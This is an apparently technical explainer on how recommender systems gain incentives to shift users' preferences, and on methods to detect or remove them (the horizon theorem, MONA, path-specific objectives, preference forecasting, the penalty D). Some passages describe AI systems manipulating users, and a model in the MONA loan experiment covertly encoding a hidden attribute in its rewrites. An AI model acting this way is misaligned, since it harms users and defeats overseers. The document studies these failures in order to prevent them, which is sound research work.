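P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This definition covers side effects as well as changes that serve the objective, so it is broader than the control incentive in the tampering diagram. It also requires specifying what counts as "doing nothing", which is awkward for a feed that has to show something. In one example, the researchers count showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

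### The conspiracy example and the horizon theorem

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but if the system shows them to him he becomes a believer. In his natural state he values being shown one at −100, and as a believer he values it at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Counting inaction as 0, showing Bob conspiracy theories for H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

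This is a loss of 100 over one step, zero over two and a gain of 100 over three. For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ, this happens whenever γ is above 0.5.

A myopic system would not shift Bob's preferences, but only if he was in his natural state when it began recommending content to him. If he already believed in conspiracies, it would keep showing him conspiracy content, because that content produces the highest reward at that step.

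Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible internal states, θ₀ and θ₁, and starts in θ₀. A particular action moves them to θ₁, and they can never go back. The process is finite and nothing in it is random. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an endless run, of following policy π from state s and internal state θ. Theorem 1 states that if some policy π satisfies

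r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon. Here s′ is the state just after the influence, ε is a positive number, and the maximum is over the policies π′ that never influence the person. In words, if the changed person can yield more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will change them.

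The proof relies on the influence causing a one-time loss but a benefit that keeps accumulating. As the number of steps grows, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero, while the gain per step stays above ε. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he can recover, but the same arithmetic applies.

"Sufficiently long" could be very long, so the theorem doesn't answer the objection that real effects may be too small for a recommender to exploit. It does show that the incentive isn't limited to polarization or any other single way of changing people.

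### What a short horizon hides

Shortening the horizon can also make a recommender less safe, as clickbait shows. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a misleading headline gets more engagement than honest news at first, then leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose honest news gets 5 units of engagement from a trusting user and clickbait gets 6, but anything shown to a disillusioned user gets 2. A system that maximizes engagement over one step picks clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait gets 6 + 2 = 8, while showing honest news both times gets 5 + 5 = 10, so a system that plans for both steps picks honest news.

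With a longer horizon, a recommender can account for the trust it loses by showing clickbait. Even then, if a session ends after two steps, the best plan is to show honest news and then clickbait, because there is no later step for the lost trust to affect. But a system that replans two steps ahead after every recommendation keeps showing honest news. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. OpenAI's turn toward long-term satisfaction follows similar reasoning.

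Different kinds of influence are rewarded at different planning horizons. If a platform lengthens its system's horizon to get rid of clickbait, the system might learn to make people addicted. If the platform shortens the horizon again, clickbait comes back. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a platform predicts how long a user will go on watching after each possible recommendation and shows the video with the highest prediction. This system can learn a long-horizon policy even though it looks myopic, since it makes one choice at a time and never plans a sequence. The prediction depends on what the recommender will show next, so each time the platform deploys the system, collects new data and retrains the predictor, it carries out a round of policy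 iteration, a standard method of reinforcement learning. With accurate enough predictions, the process converges on the best long-horizon policy.

YouTube was selecting videos by predicted session watch time in 2016. Carroll and colleagues caution that noisy predictions, changing user behavior, and platforms' filtering and reordering of results may weaken the effect in practice. Still, a company can't show that its recommender is myopic just by pointing out that it doesn't use reinforcement learning.

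A truly myopic system can also lose a lot of reward. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave as soon as they dislike a recommendation. Both types like one category of content with a probability of about 0.8. One type likes a second category with a probability of 0.95, but the other type likes it with a probability of only 0.1. A myopic system always shows the first category and gets about 4 likes per user before they leave. Always showing the second gets an average of 9.55, even though it loses most users of one type immediately. With other numbers, the best policy can outperform the myopic one by any factor. Nobody's tastes change in this model, so some of the reward a platform loses by being myopic may have nothing to do with changing people's preferences, though in this case the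 extra reward does come from driving people away.

### Foresight without later rewards

One way to recover some of that loss is to have an overseer do the planning. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system only on the reward for its current action, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can learn far-sighted behavior that the overseer approves of, but it gains nothing from secretly preparing a later reward. In the tampering diagram's terms, it has no control incentive over any later state or reward.

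In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in the rewrite by describing the same finances more or less favorably. With MONA, it did this only when the approval for each rewrite depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made.

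That result matters for platforms that want a myopic recommender but still want to reward signs of long-term value. If those signs come from what users later do, the approval depends on outcomes again. Having editors judge whether recommendations are worthwhile would avoid this, but they would have to judge an enormous number of them. MONA also can't prevent harmful behavior that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattery, and the system may still have an incentive to mislead its overseer. MONA's designers consider it unnecessary for current systems.

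### Cutting the path through the user

Myopia discards every delayed effect of a recommendation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to discard only the effects that run through the user's preferences. They call part of the environment, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. In a recommender, they treat users' preferences as delicate but let the system influence users' loyalty to the service, since a platform may reasonably win loyalty by serving people well.

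Let a be the recommendation under consideration and Z the user's preferences from then on. Ordinary training scores the recommendation by U(a, Z_a), the total reward when preferences develop under the influence of a. A path-specific objective instead uses U(a, Z_ā), where ā is some default action. The recommendation has its normal effect on everything else, but the calculation uses the preferences the person would have had under the default. In the causal diagram, this removes every path from the recommendation to later preferences, including indirect paths through the record of clicks. The recommendation can then no longer affect the reward through Z, so the control incentive over preferences disappears.

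In the cooking example, if the default holds the viewer's tastes at their starting point, even a long-horizon recommender will show cooking. If the viewer becomes interested in politics for some other reason, the recommender can update the starting point and serve the new interest. It has no incentive to preserve the old tastes or to create new ones.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the default preferences:

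- Simulate how they would develop under a policy the designer trusts.
- Use a rule for how they tend to develop naturally.
- Hold them at their current value.

They consider the simulation the most principled choice, but it depends on a good model of how people change. The other two are rougher substitutes for such a model.

The method also needs a causal diagram that separates preferences from everything else, at least partial observation of those preferences, and a moral judgment about what counts as delicate. Beyond a single step, even unlimited experiments on users can't identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions. Today's recommendation affects the record of clicks, which affects later rewards both directly and by shaping what the user sees and comes to like. An experimenter can change the recommendation but can't switch off one of these routes while leaving the other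 alone. In a simulator, the programmer can supply the missing assumptions because they know every rule.

A path-specific objective is much closer to the preference-shift penalty than its aim suggests, because it requires an estimate of what people would have wanted under another recommender. Myopia and context swapping don't require any measure of preferences.

### Shifts that nobody has an incentive to cause

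Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulator, with 100 random seeds. They trained the recommenders as usual, but used default preferences instead of actual ones to calculate the score for choosing which recommenders to copy. All three defaults reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. The default that simulated a random recommender did slightly better than the others. Context swapping reduced the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

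Users' interests still drifted considerably under every method, including when the recommender had no incentive to change them. In this simulator, people come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations cause some drift. Accurate ones cause more because they repeat topics users already like.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention so that a system causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome lies on a path from the system's decision to its reward. Cutting that path rules out intentional influence on users' preferences, but the recommendations still reach users and can still shift their preferences as a side effect.

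Removing the incentive therefore makes users safe only if their preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live among many competing attempts to persuade them. But they also describe an unstable case, in which the content that someone finds most interesting, given their current views, may happen to be the content that would radicalize them. A recommender that matched that person's interests would then radicalize them even if it had no incentive to change their views.

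Proving stability is hard because it depends on how real people respond to everything a recommender might show them. Later work hasn't removed that difficulty. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) applied path-specific objectives to deception, but in two simple games whose causal structure was known. The designer of a real feed still has to forecast how users' preferences will shift to know whether harmless-looking recommendations will change those users for the worse.

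## Forecasting preferences from records of past choices

Carroll and colleagues infer users' preferences from logged slates and choices, then predict the preferences that a new recommender would produce. Both steps rely on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.

### From preferences to choices

The assumed rule is a form of the conditional logit model, in which people pick the items they value most more often, but not always. For a user with preferences u, the probability of choosing item x from slate s is

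P(x | s, u) ∝ s(x) · exp(β x · u)

Here s(x) is the item's share of the slate, x · u is its value to the user, and β sets how decisively people act on their preferences. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its total over all items to make the probabilities add up to 1. People choose in proportion to what the slate contains if β is 0, and almost always choose the item they value most if β is very large.

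The usual logit model treats a slate as a list of items. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a mix of types of item, so the chance that a user chooses a type depends on its share of the slate. The viewer from the earlier example values cooking at 0.6 and politics at 0.4. With β = 1 and a balanced slate, they choose cooking 55 percent of the time. If politics fills 80 percent of the slate, that falls to 23 percent, although their tastes are the same. Someone who only counted clicks would conclude that the viewer preferred politics, while someone using the choice model would attribute the change to the slate.

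The rule also requires a choice from every slate. Real people often scroll past everything, and a designer could represent this by adding a "none of these" item to each slate.

### Tracking a hidden state

Preferences are part of the user's unobserved internal state z. This can be described by a hidden Markov model, in which each state depends only on the previous one and determines how likely each observation is. Here, each observation consists of the slate and the user's choice.

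Carroll and colleagues use a non-homogeneous hidden Markov model, in which the probabilities of moving from one state to another, P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ), depend on the slate. An ordinary hidden Markov model would be wrong for a recommender whose slates change people, because it keeps those probabilities the same at every step.

If someone knew these transition probabilities, they could track a user exactly. They would keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible internal state, and revise it in two steps after every slate:

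1. Multiply the belief in each state by the probability that a person in that state would have made the observed choice, then rescale so that the beliefs add up to 1.
2. Use the transition probabilities to work out where people in each state are likely to be at the next step.

Suppose every user prefers either news or sport. From a balanced slate, a news-lover chooses news with probability 0.8 and a sport-lover does so with probability 0.2. A new user, about whom nothing is known, chooses news. Seeing the slate also turns a tenth of news-lovers into sport-lovers, and no sport-lovers change.

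| | News-lover | Sport-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the choice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of choosing news | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Belief after the choice | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Belief after conversions | 0.72 | 0.28 |

If the next slate is balanced too, the user will choose news again with probability 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.632.

Without any conversions, that probability would have been 0.68. The difference of about 5 percentage points is the only evidence of the preference change in the next choice, and detecting it with reasonable confidence would take roughly 400 users with the same history. If the slate converted one news-lover in a thousand instead of one in ten, it would take about four million users. Longer histories provide more evidence, but detecting slow changes in taste still takes a lot of data.

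Forecasting further ahead repeats only the second step, because there are no new choices to learn from in the first. After four more balanced slates, the estimated probability that the user loves news falls from 0.72 to 0.47. If the platform shows only news instead, and news-only slates don't change anyone's preferences, the probability stays at 0.72. The forecast therefore depends on what the recommender shows as well as on the user.

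### Learning without the transition rule

Nobody knows the transition probabilities of real people's internal states, or even what those states consist of, so many researchers write a rule for preference change by hand. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), for instance, preferences always move toward the latest recommendation. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) starts from known psychological effects, including mere exposure (people come to like what they see often) and hedonic adaptation (people get used to pleasant things). These two effects can change preferences in opposite directions.

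Carroll and colleagues leave the rule out. They use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, which reads a user's slates and choices up to step t and outputs a belief about the user's preferences at step t + 1. The fixed choice model then combines that belief with the next slate to predict the next choice:

P(xₜ₊₁ | history, sₜ₊₁) = Σ P(xₜ₊₁ | u, sₜ₊₁) · P(u | history)

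The sum runs over all possible preferences u. Training compares this prediction with the user's choice. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of that choice, so it is larger when the choice was less expected.

In the news and sport example, consider all the users who saw one balanced slate and chose news. The network outputs a belief b that such a user now loves news, and the choice model turns this into a probability of 0.2 + 0.6b that the user picks news from another balanced slate. In the logs, 63.2 percent of these users pick news from that second slate. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability matches this figure, which happens at b = 0.72. The exact calculation also gave 0.72, but the network was trained without data on anyone's preferences and without the conversion rule.

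The network outputs a probability distribution over a user's possible preferences because a single best guess can be badly wrong. If a user probably loves either news or sport, the average of the two matches neither possibility. In the simulated test, preferences are directions on a circle, and the network's output is a weighted mix of four von Mises distributions, which are roughly bell curves wrapped around that circle, so it can have several peaks.

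### Simulating a recommender that nobody has deployed

The network looks only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues' Algorithm 1 extends the forecast by simulating the user's future choices:

1. Give the network the user's history and get a belief about their next preferences.
2. Let the new recommender pick a slate based on the same history.
3. Use the belief and the choice model to calculate the probability of each choice, and draw one choice at random.
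4. Add the slate and the simulated choice to the history as if they had really happened, and go back to the first step until the forecast reaches the desired date.
5. Repeat the whole run many times and average the beliefs at each date.

For someone with no history, the run starts from an empty record. The algorithm also forecasts behavior, because it predicts a choice at every step.

If the second slate is balanced for the user whose belief stood at 0.72, the simulated user chooses news in 63.2 percent of runs, and the belief after the conversions is 0.82. In the other runs the user chooses sport, and the belief drops to 0.35. The average across all runs is 0.648, which equals 0.72 × 0.9. When the slates are fixed in advance, simulating choices doesn't change the average, because simulated choices add no evidence about the user.

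The simulated choices matter when the recommender reacts to them. Suppose one recommender always shows a balanced slate, while another shows only news to anyone who has just chosen news. After the third slate, the average belief in news is 0.58 under the first recommender and 0.64 under the second. The second figure is higher because that recommender protects the likely news-lovers from conversion. A real feed reacts to nearly every click, so a forecast that skipped the simulated choices would miss much of what the feed does.

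Each simulated choice comes from the network's own prediction, so an error at one step enters the history used to predict the next. A new recommender may also produce histories unlike any in the training data, so the method needs logs from varied recommenders.

### What a user would have wanted otherwise

A forecast starts from users as they are now. If the old recommender has already pushed someone's tastes to an extreme, the forecast may show little further change and miss the harm. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimate counterfactual preferences, the ones the same person would have had with a different recommender from the start.

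If the transition probabilities are known, we can estimate the user's preferences under the other recommender by inferring their initial state from the full record and running the model forward from there. Suppose the user in the example chose news from the first balanced slate and sport from the second. After the first choice, the probability that they started out loving news was 0.8. The second choice lowers it to 0.57, because someone who started out loving sport would have been more likely to make that choice. The probability that they still loved news when making the second choice is only 0.39, since they may have switched to loving sport in between.

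When the transition probabilities are unknown, the method uses two networks. One takes everything except the user's first interaction and estimates the probability of each possible set of initial preferences. The choice model converts these probabilities into a prediction of the user's first choice, and the network is trained to make that prediction match the actual choice. The method then updates the estimate using the first choice itself, multiplying the probability of each set of preferences by the probability that those preferences would have led to that choice.

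The other network takes this belief about initial preferences as an extra input and learns to predict the user's logged choices, since the logs contain no counterfactual choices to train on. Once trained, the network can run Algorithm 1 from an empty history, with the other recommender picking the slates. Carroll and colleagues didn't need to simulate choices in their experiments, because the recommender they use for comparison shows the same random mix at every step, whatever the user chooses. They instead trained the network to output the counterfactual preferences directly.

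The two-network method loses some information because it passes only the initial preferences, and not the rest of the internal state, from one network to the other. For example, two people might both begin with a mild preference for news and then see months of sport, with the first coming to prefer sport within a week and the second never doing so. We can tell from their logs that the first is much more impressionable, but if the first network estimates the same initial preferences for both people, the second network will forecast the same counterfactual for both. The simulated test could not measure how much this loss matters, because all its users start with the same expectations and are equally open to change, and differ at the outset only in their preferences.

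Logs from recommenders that respond to clicks pose another difficulty. Suppose the old recommender showed only news to everyone who first chose news. The second slate then reveals the first choice. A network trained to predict that choice from later interactions will do best by treating an all-news slate as proof that the user began as a news-lover, although a single news choice supports a probability of only 0.8. Carroll and colleagues' simulated logs avoid this problem because the recommenders that produced them ignored earlier choices, but most real feeds take those choices into account.

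### Why the choice model has to be assumed

Carroll and colleagues call it "almost a necessity" to assume a choice model, though it would be better to learn that from the logs as well. Baum-Welch, the standard algorithm for learning both parts of a hidden Markov model at once, requires the size of the hidden state to be specified in advance, and nobody knows how many dimensions a person's internal state has.

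"Necessity" is slightly too strong for hidden Markov models in general. Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, proved that observations can determine the number of states, the transition probabilities and the pattern of observations from each state, without assuming a form for that pattern. But the proof requires a finite number of states that all behave differently and transition probabilities that never change, so slates that alter people's preferences break the conditions. A platform could keep the probabilities fixed by showing everyone the same mix at every step, but it would then learn only how that mix changes people. The chain must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out the small example above, where no sport-lover goes back to news.

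Alexandrovich and colleagues' result also leaves the states without labels. It could reveal that people in one state choose news 73.1 percent of the time, but it would not reveal how much they like news. With two items in equal shares, the logit rule gives

P(news) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference in value between the two items. A probability of 0.731 fits β = 1 with a gap of 1, and it fits β = 2 with a gap of 0.5 equally well. Only the product of the two affects the choice.

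A change in β can look like a shift in preferences, which is a serious problem for measuring such shifts. Suppose a platform redesigns its app so that people tap the wrong video less often. Their tastes stay the same, with a gap of 1, but β rises from 1 to 2, and they now choose news 88 percent of the time. An analyst who still assumes β = 1 will mistake the more consistent choices for a stronger taste for news and infer that the gap has grown to 2.

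A constant error in β does less damage. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the general problem of inferring what someone values from their behavior. It proves that for noisily rational choosers, like those in the logit model, a wrong β rescales the inferred values but doesn't change their order. If the error is the same for everyone at all times, it doesn't change the comparison between recommenders either, because every total changes by the same factor. If the error differs between people or changes over time, the totals add up values measured in different units. The paper also proves that the inferred order is guaranteed only if every part of the model other than β is correct.

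In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues fix the length of every preference vector at 1. If a person's taste is steady and there are enough kinds of item, this separates taste from decisiveness, because the direction in which the choices lean shows the taste and how tightly they cluster shows the decisiveness, β. But a fixed-length vector cannot represent someone who has lost interest in everything, and real tastes may change in strength as well as direction.

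### Different beliefs, same choices

Even a correct choice model may not be enough to identify users' preferences. Suppose a third kind of user is indifferent between news and sport. If half of a group choose news from a balanced slate, the whole group may be indifferent, or it may consist of equal numbers of news-lovers and sport-lovers. The predicted choices are the same in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about polarization.

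A second choice helps tell the two groups apart. If everyone is indifferent, half of those who chose news once will choose it again. In the divided group, 68 percent will, if no one's tastes change. The network could still give the wrong belief before the first choice and the right one after it, because training scores each prediction separately and doesn't require the beliefs at different steps to be consistent.

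An uneven slate helps distinguish indifferent users from a group split evenly between news-lovers and sport-lovers. If news makes up 80 percent of the slate, indifferent users choose news 80 percent of the time. News-lovers choose it 94 percent of the time and sport-lovers 50 percent, so the divided group averages 72 percent. The network must output its belief about a user's preferences before it receives the next slate, so if users with the same history then receive different slates, a single belief must account for all their choices. The logs therefore need some randomness in the slates, or data from several recommenders that would treat the same user differently.

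*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) shows that full variation in the available options recovers all the ordinal information about a population's preferences, meaning which items people rank above others. Estimates of how strongly people prefer one item to another still depend on the assumed choice model.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs may fit the same choices, but say this was not a problem in their experiments. The von Mises distributions gave the network an inductive bias, a built-in tendency toward some answers over others, which was enough for it to recover good estimates. This is a fair reply for the simulation, but the simulated users' initial preferences also came from a bell curve, so the bias suited them well. It may suit real users less well if their tastes are distributed differently.

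The researchers also gave the method a choice model with the wrong values of β. The less accurate the choice model was, the worse the network predicted choices it had not seen in training. A platform could use this to compare candidate choice models on real data, where it can't check the preferences themselves. The comparison would catch some errors, but it can't distinguish between two models that trade decisiveness against strength of taste exactly, as in the example of 0.731, because they predict the same choices.

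### Inferring preferences from behavior

The ambiguity extends well beyond the logit model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of someone's behavior into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how they act on those wants, including their mistakes. The logit model is a simple example of a planner.

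Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior. More data cannot help, because the theorem already assumes we know how the person acts in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either, where an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and some useless ones contain little more than that. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do at every moment. Another is that they want the opposite and always fail. In the logit model, reversing the signs of both β and u leaves every choice unchanged, but turns a viewer who picks what they like into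 one who is drawn to what they dislike.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that an explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these because it must describe biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

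Carroll and colleagues get around the theorem by fixing the planner, the model of how preferences lead to choices. An example in an appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann shows the drawback. A system shows people a manipulative advertisement, they buy the product, and the system infers that they really like it. The advertisement may have changed what they want, or it may have overridden their judgment while their preferences stayed the same. The purchases are the same in both cases, but a fixed choice model always attributes the change to preferences. If a feed made people more compulsive without making them any keener on what they watched, the forecast would show a new taste. That is consistent with defining preferences as whatever drives choices at a given moment, but it makes the forecast harder to judge, because a loss of control would look the same as a new interest.

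### Adding other evidence

Some later work tries to learn the planner instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, did this with simulated agents that moved around a small grid looking for rewards. Some were shortsighted, for example, and others overconfident. To avoid the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent was close to optimal or that they already knew its rewards on some of the tasks.

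Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the learned planner was a neural network that only approximated planning, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with known human biases. For a recommender, the equivalent of a task with known rewards might be users whose preferences the platform had learned in some other way, such as through careful interviews.

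*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) gives a more hopeful result. When people choose between two options without knowing all the facts, their decisions can reveal exactly how they trade off the possible outcomes, even if they don't decide optimally. Greater uncertainty makes this easier. But the analysis covers only separate decisions, which are much simpler than a feed that changes its user.

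It may also help to record how long people take to choose. Economists usually infer that someone prefers news to sport if they choose it more than half the time, but that depends on an assumption about the randomness in their choices. The person might usually prefer news slightly but occasionally prefer sport so strongly that sport is worth more to them on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that response times can rule this out. People typically decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so strong preferences for sport would produce quick sport choices.

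If the person chooses news with probability p, the test is whether, for every time t,

F_sport(t) ≤ p / (1 − p) × F_news(t)

where F_sport(t) is the fraction of sport choices made within time t, and F_news(t) is the same for news. Put more simply, whatever time limit one sets, the person must have made at least as many news choices as sport choices within it. If so, news is worth at least as much to them as sport, whatever form the randomness takes.

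Response time may also help measure the strength of a preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) points out that users who strongly prefer to skip a product tend to do so quickly, which a record of the skip alone would not show. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), strength is especially hard to infer from choices when each comparison occurs only once, as it often does in a feed. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices and response times in a way that keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned preferences.

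These methods mostly concern people with stable preferences choosing between two options. In a feed, a pause before a click may mean that someone is undecided, reading the headline or talking to a friend, and preferences may change from one choice to the next. Still, platforms can easily record timing, and it is one of the few kinds of evidence that might distinguish a stronger taste from a more careful choice. When someone's choices become more consistent, a stronger taste is the likelier explanation if they also become faster, but if they become slower, the person may just be taking more care.

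A platform could also forecast behavior instead of preferences, which would require no choice model. Carroll and colleagues mention this option but note that it loses the underlying structure of preferences. The viewer who likes cooking but picks politics 77 percent of the time, because politics fills most of the slate, would look the same as someone who had come to love politics.

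## Scoring a shift against a safe baseline

A forecast can show that a new recommender would raise a viewer's taste for politics from 0.4 to 1.0, but someone still has to decide whether that matters. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from the safe shifts as a warning, without trying to say which shifts are bad. They argue that nobody has to know the best shift, because a shift close to one that people already trust is unlikely to be very bad.

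### The measure D

To score a recommender, take each item that a user chooses from its slates and value the item twice. The first value uses the user's preferences at that moment, uₜ, and the second uses the preferences that the same user would have had on the safe course, vₜ. D is the sum of the differences:

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

Here E is the expected value, because the user's choices and preferences are uncertain.

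In the cooking example, suppose the viewer's tastes don't change on the safe course. Five political videos are worth 3.8 by the viewer's changing tastes and 2.0 by the original ones, so D is 1.8. Five cooking videos are worth 3.0 either way, so D is 0. A high D means that much of the engagement depends on tastes the user wouldn't have had on the safe course.

When the safe course is uncertain, D is an average over the possibilities, so it can penalize a recommender for leading a user to an outcome that the designer considers safe. Suppose someone would naturally come to love either news or sport, with equal probability, and a recommender turns them into a news-lover and shows them news. Each item is worth 1 by their current preferences but 0.5 on average by the safe ones, so D rises by 0.5 per item. If the designer could tell from the user's record that they would have come to love news anyway,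 the penalty would disappear. D therefore works better when the safe course is estimated separately for each user than when it is estimated once for the whole population.

### Initial preferences and natural shifts

The simplest safe baseline is the user's initial preferences, u₀, held fixed. It needs no theory of how people ought to change, but it penalizes any recommender that serves a new interest. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and warn that a system that only minimized the distance from u₀ would act to keep people's tastes from changing. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection to treating any significant change from a person's initial state as harm. A news recommender that keeps readers informed changes their beliefs, as they would want it to.

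The other baseline is the natural preference shift. Ideally, this is how a person's preferences would change if they had access to all content, could process all of it and fully controlled their own development. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a recommender that picks slates at random. It cannot steer anyone, because its slates don't respond to what the user does. It also gives the user a fair sample of what exists, whereas someone whose feed shows only politics may conclude that the platform offers little else, and adapt to that.

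Random slates still influence the viewer. In the cooking example, half of the videos in a random feed would be political, so the viewer's taste for politics would rise by about 0.1 per step until it approached its maximum of 1. After a dozen steps, a political video would be worth nearly 1 under the natural baseline and a cooking video 0.6, so there would be almost no penalty for showing politics. That may be reasonable, since the viewer would have come to love politics without any targeting. But a random slate reflects the platform's mix of content. If nine tenths of the videos were political, the "natural" taste for politics would grow almost twice as fast.

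Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation mentions other ways to picture life without the recommender, including a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. These could give quite different baselines for the same person. The paper also raises the question of what to do if natural shifts would make people more polarized, or move them to the left or right. Choosing the random recommender as the baseline implicitly answers these political questions.

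### From the penalty to a training objective

A designer can calculate D to compare recommenders before release, or subtract it from engagement during training. Let nₜ be the user's preferences under the random recommender, and let ν₁ and ν₂ be the weights on the two penalties. The objective is then

Σ E[xₜ · uₜ] − ν₁ D(u, u₀) − ν₂ D(u, n)

Both penalties contain the engagement term xₜ · uₜ, so collecting terms gives

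Σ E[(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) xₜ · uₜ + ν₁ xₜ · u₀ + ν₂ xₜ · nₜ]

As long as ν₁ and ν₂ add up to less than 1, dividing everything by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂ doesn't change which policy scores highest. The result is the objective that Carroll and colleagues use:

Σ E[xₜ · uₜ + ν₁′ xₜ · u₀ + ν₂′ xₜ · nₜ]

where ν₁′ = ν₁ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) and ν₂′ = ν₂ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂).

All three terms had equal weight in the simulated experiments, so ν₁ and ν₂ were both 1/3. If the two penalties each had a weight of 1/2, the user's current preferences would drop out of the objective. With larger weights, the recommender's score would fall whenever the user enjoyed something.

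Carroll and colleagues describe the sum as hedging. They don't know what value to give a change in preference, so they combine several reasonable ways to value what the recommender shows.

The recommender trains on simulated users. At each step, the program uses the simulated record so far to estimate three sets of preferences: the user's initial ones, their current ones, and the ones they would have now if the random recommender had picked their slates. The recommender then picks a slate, the learned user model simulates a choice, and the program scores the chosen item against all three sets. A simple forecast isn't enough to train the recommender because the third estimate is a counterfactual.

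The printed version of this procedure, Algorithm 3, appears to contain a sign error. It adds D to the engagement reward, but the stated objective subtracts it. In the cooking example, with a weight of 1 and original tastes as the baseline, adding D would reward the shift by raising the score for politics from 3.8 to 5.6 while leaving cooking at 3.0. The simulated tests presumably used the right sign, because the penalized long-horizon recommender stayed closer to the safe courses than the unpenalized one did.

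### What the penalty restrains

Carroll and colleagues call D a distance, but a true distance is never negative and is zero only between identical things. D has neither property. Suppose a user's tastes turn from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while on the safe course they would have stayed at (1, 0). The contribution to D depends on which item the user chooses:

| Chosen item | Value by current tastes | Value by safe tastes | D |
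|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The user's tastes have changed completely in every row. A recommender that caused this change could avoid the penalty by showing items that suit the old and new tastes equally well. If it went back to items the user used to like, it would earn a bonus, because the penalty would be negative and subtracting it would raise the score.

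The penalty therefore limits what the recommender shows more directly than it limits changes in the user's preferences. With equal weights, the three terms add up to x · (u + u₀ + n), so the objective scores each item as it would for a person whose tastes were the average of u, u₀ and n.

This still gives a long-horizon recommender an indirect incentive not to change people. Suppose all items and preferences are vectors of length 1, as in the simulated experiments. If the user's current, initial and natural preferences are all (1, 0), the best item scores 3. If their current preferences shift to (0, 1), no item can score more than 2.24, because no item matches all three.

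The two baselines sometimes disagree. If the initial tastes are (1, 0) and the natural ones have moved to (0, 1), the maximum score per item is 2.24 for a user whose tastes match either baseline, but 2.41 for one whose tastes are halfway between them. The score is therefore highest for tastes that match neither safe baseline. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace D. A measure that compared the preferences directly would at least register every change.

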